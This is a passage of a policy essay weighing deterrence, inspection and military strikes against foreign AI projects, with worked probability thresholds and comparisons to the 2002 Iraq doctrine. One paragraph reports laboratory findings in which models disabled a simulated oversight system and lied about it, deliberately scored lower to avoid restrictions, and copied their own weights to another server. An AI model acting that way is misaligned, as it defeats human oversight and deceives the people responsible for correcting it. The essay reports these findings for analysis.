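Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge number of AIs in a rival country were designing the next generation of AIs without human help. They expect governments to learn of this mainly through espionage at first. Later, governments might agree to verify the location of chips and let AI systems help inspect data centres.

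The start of a recursion is in principle a more sensible trigger than a count of calculations because it is closer to the feared danger, but it is harder to see from outside. A satellite can show that a data centre is large and hot, but not whether people or AIs are choosing the experiments. To learn that, a rival would need a source inside the company or access to its computers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments escalate gradually, starting with interference milder than force, and hold talks about which activities each side would find intolerable. They also advise countries not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They think these measures would make deterrence more stable than a race in which frightened governments attack without warning, and could lead to agreements with real enforcement.

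Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this in September 2025, three months after the first American strikes on Iran and five months before the second. The comparison fits their prediction that powerful states will act against a technology they fear, but it gives less reason to expect stability, because the first strikes did not settle the dispute.

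### Where is the red line?

Progress towards ASI may have no single moment that both sides would recognise, as they would a nuclear launch. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that a country could expand its computing power so gradually that its rival never saw one step worth fighting over. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, has objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

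Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to artificial superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Governments could make their limits clearer through talks or, if talks failed, through early and limited sabotage.

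Vague threats can probably deter rivals. But a government that is about to carry out such a threat has to decide whether its rival has crossed the line, and intelligence analysts cannot gather evidence of that without knowing where the line is. The vagueness also makes it easier for a frightened government to conclude that its rival has gone too far.

### Mistakes, escalation and hidden projects

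The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks governments will often misread the evidence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because new algorithms leave nothing for satellites to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors' models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

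Arnold adds that each side may see a reason to strike first if it expects the other to. Spying could make this worse, since an agent who steals a company's secrets to check on its progress can also use them to catch up. A government might plant false information to seem further behind than it is, which would give its rival reason to distrust reassuring evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame this on the race to build ASI, not on MAIM. That is a fair defence of their prediction, since governments might attack on bad evidence even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. It works less well for their advice, because a government that has prepared for sabotage and come to see it as legitimate, as they recommend, may be quicker to act on a false alarm.

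Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat would deter at all. They argue that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that continued would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They write that if it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

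This inference is the weakest part of their case. A country whose rivals have threatened to sabotage its data centres has good reason to protect them, whether it is building an ASI or running an ordinary chatbot. Iraq and Iran posed the same difficulty.

A project that survived the first attack might also move. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers whether developers could continue in protected underground sites or split the work among many places. Delaney answers that the computing power is now concentrated and fairly easy to disrupt, and that protecting it would take long enough for a rival to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja add that today's largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat.

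These replies depend on AI continuing to need huge buildings full of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI, and that better algorithms could eventually make consumer machines dangerous, so their draft would restrict research as well as chips. If they are right, the physical evidence of a dangerous project is better now than it will be later. A government that accepts this will feel pressure to act early, as Israel did over Osirak.

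### Delaney's estimate

Delaney also estimates how likely it is that MAIM will slow AI development, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that fears being left behind. The estimate has three parts, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- a 70 percent chance that China comes to believe an American ASI would leave it almost powerless;
- a 60 percent chance that China then interferes strongly enough to set American AI back by six months or more;
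- a 60 percent chance that the United States then gives way and does not risk a world war.

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and their product is about 25 percent. Lowering each by ten percentage points would make it 15 percent, and raising each by ten would make it 39 percent.

The same figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China interferes seriously and the United States does not back down, which is two-thirds as likely as the outcome in which deterrence works. Some of those confrontations might end without a war, but an advocate of MAIM has to count them against it. The 70 percent figure is about what China will believe, so China could act even if the United States was not close to building ASI.

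### How the two proposals compare with the Strategy

The 2002 Strategy loosened the traditional test for striking first, and both AI proposals loosen it in different places.

| | The Strategy | The treaty and MIRI's draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | An attack with WMD | An ASI that kills everyone | A rival that dominates the world with ASI or loses control of it |
| Evidence of hostile intent | The record and aims of rogue states and terrorists | None needed; breaking the training limits is enough | A bid for dominance, since rivals cannot trust promises |
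| In place of an imminent attack | The enemy's "capabilities and objectives" | Forbidden work that has begun or soon will | AI research that no longer needs people |
| Uncertainty set aside | When and where the enemy will attack | Whether this project would produce an ASI | Whether the project would succeed, and how the winner would behave |
| Who decides | The president | The government that acts, with a later review | Each rival government |

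The treaty differs most from the Strategy on intent. The Bush administration had to make a case about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Under the treaty, a developer's intentions do not matter, because an ASI built to cure cancer could kill as many people as one built for war. This removes the question that intelligence agencies find hardest to answer, but it raises the question of whether an ASI would kill people at all. AI researchers disagree about that, whereas in 2002 everyone agreed that a nuclear bomb would kill people if it went off.

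Hendrycks and Khoja still appeal to a form of hostile intent. They write that pursuing dominance through ASI can count as an act of war, which makes sabotage a kind of self-defence. A government might have other reasons for building an ASI, such as economic growth or fear that its rival will build one first, but in their argument these reasons make little difference because its rivals have to plan for what it could do.

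In all three arguments, uncertainty is a reason to act sooner. The Strategy made this argument about uncertainty over the time and place of an attack. Article I of the treaty bans work that materially advances towards ASI because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". But the Strategy's argument assumed an enemy who meant to attack, while the treaty's ban could cover a project that would never have become dangerous. In that respect the treaty is closer to Cheney's one percent remark. It would also normally lead to an investigation first, as Cheney's remark did in the case of the Pakistani scientists.

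The treaty is much stricter than the Strategy about how a government may use force. The White House's 2002 limits were only promises, but Article XII makes similar limits binding. It requires a published statement, named targets, conditions for stopping and a review. It also forbids using force as a pretext for regime change, which Jay Bybee had thought might be a proportionate response to Iraq.

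Another advantage of the treaty is that its members would have accepted the limits in advance, as Iraq did in 1991, so a breach by a member would count under Michael Walzer's test. Countries that never joined would not have accepted the limits, but Article XII and the presumption about purpose apply to them too.

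## Would catastrophic AI risk justify acting on thin evidence?

Supporters of MIRI's treaty and of MAIM offer a good deal of evidence that artificial superintelligence would be dangerous. A government deciding whether to attack a foreign data centre also needs evidence about that data centre. It could easily mistake good evidence about the technology for evidence about the data centre.

### How dangerous is the technology?

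AI researchers often express this risk as a single number, p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has said 99.99 percent. Elon Musk has said about 20 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

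Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The guesses also cover different events, since some people mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. They are also not independent, because these people have presumably read the same arguments and each other's interviews. The numbers show that many people who know the technology well are worried, but are weak evidence for any particular figure.

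Experiments on existing models give more direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them with guidance from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. In one study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. One model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

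These behaviours were crude and mostly appeared in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet escape human control, partly because the systems could not work alone for long enough. But they reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown to more than two and a half times its February length by December, so their judgement goes out of date quickly.

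The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to estimate the danger by argument in *AI Survival Stories*. They list four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs turn out to have goals that leave people alive, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. The risk is about 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the others have failed, 0.16 percent if that chance is 20 percent, and 66 percent if it is 90 percent.

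Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Their conclusion also covers the next few thousand years, so even an exact figure would be little help to a government judging a data centre it is watching this month. They also say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. That is a fair demand in a debate about a technology, but a government that made it of a foreign laboratory would be asking for proof of innocence, as the United States did of Iraq.

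### How dangerous is this project?

Suppose satellite images and chip sales records lead a government to believe there is a 30 percent chance that a foreign site is doing work the treaty would prohibit. Suppose also that such work would have a 10 percent chance of reaching ASI, and that ASI would then have a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.3 percent chance that the site will cause a catastrophe.

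An official who applied a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI to the site would overstate the danger by a factor of about thirty-three, because the 10 percent is only the last step in the chain. The survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite has the same limit, since the answers don't indicate which laboratory would build a dangerous AI, or when.

Evidence for the middle step is the hardest to get. Inspectors can count chips, and spies may learn what a laboratory is working on, but neither can say with much confidence whether the work will lead to ASI. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to reliably tell whether today's abilities would grow into a danger of this kind. They also thought it hard to say when a model would be dangerous enough to require safeguards, or to know when a developer had reached that point.

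Proof that the site was doing prohibited work would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.3 percent to 1 percent, the threshold in Cheney's rule. An official who followed that rule would then treat the catastrophe as certain, even though nobody had shown that the site could build an ASI.

The steps may also be connected. A government that hides its AI work from inspectors may be more careless than most, though secrecy alone is weak evidence of this. If carelessness raises the chance of catastrophe from an ASI to 30 percent, the site's total risk rises to 0.9 percent.

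### A strike on a nuclear power

Suppose the site is in a country with nuclear weapons, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that a strike has a 50 percent chance of averting the catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion.

The strike would cause an expected 50 million deaths through war, and would avert 4 billion if the site were certain to cause a catastrophe. It would therefore save lives on average only if the probability of catastrophe were above 50 million divided by 4 billion, or 1.25 percent. The site's probability is 0.3 percent, so the strike would avert an average of 12 million deaths and cause 50 million.

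The 50 percent chance of success is generous. If other countries or companies would build the same system anyway, destroying one site might cause only a short delay. If the strike has a 5 percent chance of averting the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. Then no discovery about the site could justify the attack, because even if the site were certain to build an ASI, the chance of catastrophe would be only 10 percent. The attacker would need a higher estimate of the danger of ASI itself, and spying cannot settle the dispute over that danger.

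A strike could also increase the danger from AI. With a 50 percent chance of success, it lowers the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. But if it frightened the country into rebuilding hastily and in secret, and this raised the chance of a catastrophe from another site by more than 0.15 points, the total risk from AI would be higher than before, even without a nuclear war.

The threshold is much lower if the site is in a country that cannot hit back. If a strike there would kill 10,000 people and again had a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would be 1 in 400,000. A government could then use the formula to justify bombing a weak country on almost no evidence. If it bombed a thousand such sites, each with a 1 in 300,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, it would kill ten million people, and there would be a greater than 99 percent chance that none of the sites was dangerous.

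It would be more sensible to distrust the inputs than to accept this result, though someone who thinks human extinction outweighs everything might accept it. Nobody can tell a 1 in 300,000 chance from a 1 in 30 million chance by studying satellite photographs, so a decision that depends on the difference is close to arbitrary. The problem gets worse if L also includes everyone who might live in future, because the threshold can then fall as low as one likes. A nuclear war might destroy that future too, so anyone who counts it should count it on both sides of the comparison.

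### Inspection, pause, sanctions and force

A government that lacks the evidence for a strike can still respond in other ways. The table applies the same formula to four responses, in order of the harm they would cause. The figures for harm and probability are invented, and harm other than deaths, such as poverty or delayed medicines, is converted into an equivalent number of deaths.

| Response | If the suspicion was false | Cost | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Threshold |
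|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors go home, perhaps with some secrets | 100 | 10% | 1 in 8 million |
| A pause of a few months | Work resumes and its benefits arrive late | 20,000 | 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Broad sanctions | Governments can lift them, but lost income stays lost | 1 million | 5% | 1 in 400 |
| A strike on a nuclear power | Nobody can undo the deaths or easily stop the war | 50 million | 50% | 1 in 80 |

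At 1 in 333, the site easily passes the test for an inspection and a pause. Sanctions pass narrowly, and would fail if their chance of working were 3 percent instead of 5. Force clearly fails. Thin evidence can therefore justify an inspection without justifying a strike.

Inspection should also come first because the result can change what the government does next. Suppose inspectors would detect prohibited work 80 percent of the time when it existed and wrongly report it 5 percent of the time when it did not. A report of prohibited work would then raise the chance that it existed from 30 to 87 percent, and the chance of catastrophe to 0.87 percent. A clean report would lower those chances to 8 percent and 0.08 percent, which would remove the case for sanctions.

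Neither report would justify a strike, even at the lower threshold of 1.25 percent. Inspectors would also need evidence of how advanced the work was. If they found that AI systems were doing nearly all the research, and this raised the chance of reaching ASI from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.4 percent. That would justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of averting the catastrophe, but not if others would soon build the same system.

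A developer can also take precautions with its own project, without accusing anyone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security that protects its weights from theft. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

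Anthropic acted on evidence about the general danger, with no sign that this model was about to cause harm. That is almost no evidence by the standards of self-defence, but pausing training required very little evidence because the company bore most of the burden itself and could resume whenever it chose.

The benefit was probably small too. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The group expected more from another Anthropic measure, waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on improving AI. If Anthropic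 continued this as AI took over more of that research, it might delay the research's full automation by about two weeks.

Even a voluntary pause is hard for outsiders to judge. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. As a partial answer, Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with about as much access as employees have. A government worried about a foreign project would want something similar.

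### The evidence dilemma

The case for acting on thin evidence is strongest when better evidence would come too late. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but if AI abilities leap, waiting for stronger evidence could make harm impossible to prevent.

A warning might not come. By 2026 models had become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that a developer might therefore release a model without discovering what it could do. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

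Whether it is better to strike at once or wait depends on how often a warning would come in time. Suppose a site has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the 1.25 percent threshold. Striking at once averts 200 million expected deaths and causes 50 million, a net saving of 150 million. The government could instead strike only after a clear warning, which would also appear in 1 percent of harmless cases. If the warning comes in time in 90 percent of dangerous cases, waiting saves about 177 million lives, more than striking at once. If it comes in time in only 20 percent, waiting saves about 39 million. The two policies are equally good when the warning comes in time in about 76 percent of dangerous cases.

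This is a serious argument, and Iraq does not refute it, because a nuclear programme usually leaves traces for years. But the argument assumes a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from one site, and the lack of a later warning is not evidence for that figure. If the chance is 0.3 percent, a strike does more harm than good whether or not a warning would come.

Scher and colleagues add that societies already take strict measures, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent chance of extinction and could kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison supports strict rules for AI, including a requirement that developers show their models are safe, but it gives less support to using force. A regulator can demand proof of safety from a nuclear power station because it has legal authority over the operator and can enter the building, and if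 it is not satisfied, it can shut the reactor down without killing anyone.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, argues that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but also that a developer cannot wait for severe harms before responding. It therefore prepares for some risks now and postpones others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. It relies on faster safety research to leave enough time to address the postponed risks. Unlike a government's decision to bomb a data centre, such a plan can still be revised after the company has acted on it and learned more.

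Developers and governments can also agree in advance on what evidence will trigger which precautions, and some companies' safety policies already specify this. Doing so makes them choose a standard of proof before they are frightened, though it does not make the evidence easier to interpret. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous training, but expects disputes over when to use it because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

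### Numbers that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the method of multiplying these probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change society over decades. They point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. For an AI catastrophe there are no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude.

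The other terms in the formula are also uncertain, including whether they are positive or negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might make a catastrophe more likely, because many other systems would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. If they are right, a government could accept the drawbacks of a restriction and end up with more risk.

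Their objection is a good reason not to bomb anyone over a figure like 0.3 percent. It does not let a government avoid the decision, because doing nothing also has consequences that nobody can calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. The formula can help to find them. In the example, the first two steps give a 3 percent chance that the site would produce an ASI. The table's thresholds then show how dangerous an ASI must be to justify each response:

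- Inspection is worthwhile if the chance that an ASI causes a catastrophe is above about 0.0004 percent.
- A pause requires about 0.8 percent.
- Sanctions require about 8 percent.
- A strike on a nuclear power requires about 42 percent.

Nearly everyone who thinks the danger is real could agree to an inspection. Amodei's and Hinton's estimates of the risk would support sanctions but not a strike. Yampolskiy's would support a strike, but not if others were going to build the system anyway.

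Other parts of their case are less convincing. They argue that AI changes society slowly because businesses adopt it slowly. Slow adoption limits how fast unemployment can rise, but not how fast a model could do harm if it escaped control inside its developer's own data centre. They also regard the usual description of the uncontrollable superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears as incoherent, and doubt that anyone will build it, but that doubt is a prediction and could be wrong. In November 2026 the research group METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

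In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. They recall that the US government once limited exports of encryption software, which it feared would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that a precaution can do harm by blocking something useful. It also shows that a government can reverse a mistaken restriction, whereas it could not undo the deaths caused by a mistaken military strike.

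They also expect demands for government power to keep growing. If cheaper methods let more people build capable models, a government that wants to stop them will have to control more research and more computers each year. A government that relied on force would likewise have to look for smaller data centres after destroying the largest ones, and the evidence for those would be thinner.

A government that is behind in AI also has a motive to exaggerate the threat, because an attack on the leader would give it time to catch up whether or not the leader's work is reckless. It may exaggerate sincerely, since people find it easy to believe what suits them. Most American analysts misread Iraq's aluminium tubes, even though they could measure them. A claim that a foreign model is a few months from automating AI research would be much harder for other countries to check.

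### How AI differs from WMD in 2002

Hostile intent matters less for AI, so analysts would need to know how carefully a developer trains and tests its models. Amodei similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

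If he is right, a rival can offer to help make the project safer, an option the United States did not have with Saddam. Halving the chance that an ASI would cause a catastrophe, from 10 to 5 percent, would lower the site's total risk from 0.3 to 0.15 percent. The strike in the example would lower the risk by the same amount, but with a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war. A developer who would die in the catastrophe has good reason to accept such help, though they may suspect a trick. MIRI would object that nobody yet knows how to make an ASI safe, in which case a rival has little help to offer.

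The accuser may also be running the same kind of project. In 2002 the United States had nuclear weapons, but they did not make an Iraqi attack more likely. An American ASI, however, might be as hard to control as a Chinese one. If a government is certain that its own companies are doing the work it suspects at the foreign site, and the other chances are the same, the risk from its own project is 1 percent, more than three times the 0.3 percent from the foreign site. The government could also halt its own project without spying on anyone or starting a war.

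The usual reply is that someone worse will win the race. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when a careful company moves quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when a less careful rival does, the careful company makes matters worse by stopping alone.

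The arithmetic is sound, but each competitor can assume that it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. It also holds only if the rival would not stop too. Lifland would test this by pausing American research at once, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then trying hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause, so the test would sacrifice some or all of the American lead but would not go on indefinitely.

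A frightened government would also be attacking something many other people use. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that private companies play a much larger part in it than they did in the early development of nuclear weapons. One data centre might train a dangerous model and also run software for hospitals and banks. Iraq's aluminium tubes had two possible uses, but a large data centre has thousands, so its existence is weaker evidence of any one of them. Destroying it would also do more harm to bystanders.

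AI may nevertheless be easier to verify than some of the weapons people feared in Iraq. A biological weapon can fit in a jar, whereas the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory because this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, chips might report their own location, if engineers can stop owners from tampering with them.

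Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A developer could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat some of it on computers that both sides trust, but nobody has built such computers yet. Another method is to limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough for a chatbot to answer questions but too little for the chips to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only small changes to existing equipment. They warn that most of their other methods need years of development, and that a government might try to evade inspectors by spreading a training run across many small sites.

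Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling enriched uranium limits nuclear weapons. Uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, while the main techniques of AI are public and competitors can match a leading model within months. This objection is strong against any plan to keep an existing ability out of other hands permanently, but weaker against a plan to watch the few projects large enough to go beyond what anyone has built. In 2026 those projects still need a great many chips, which an inspector can count.
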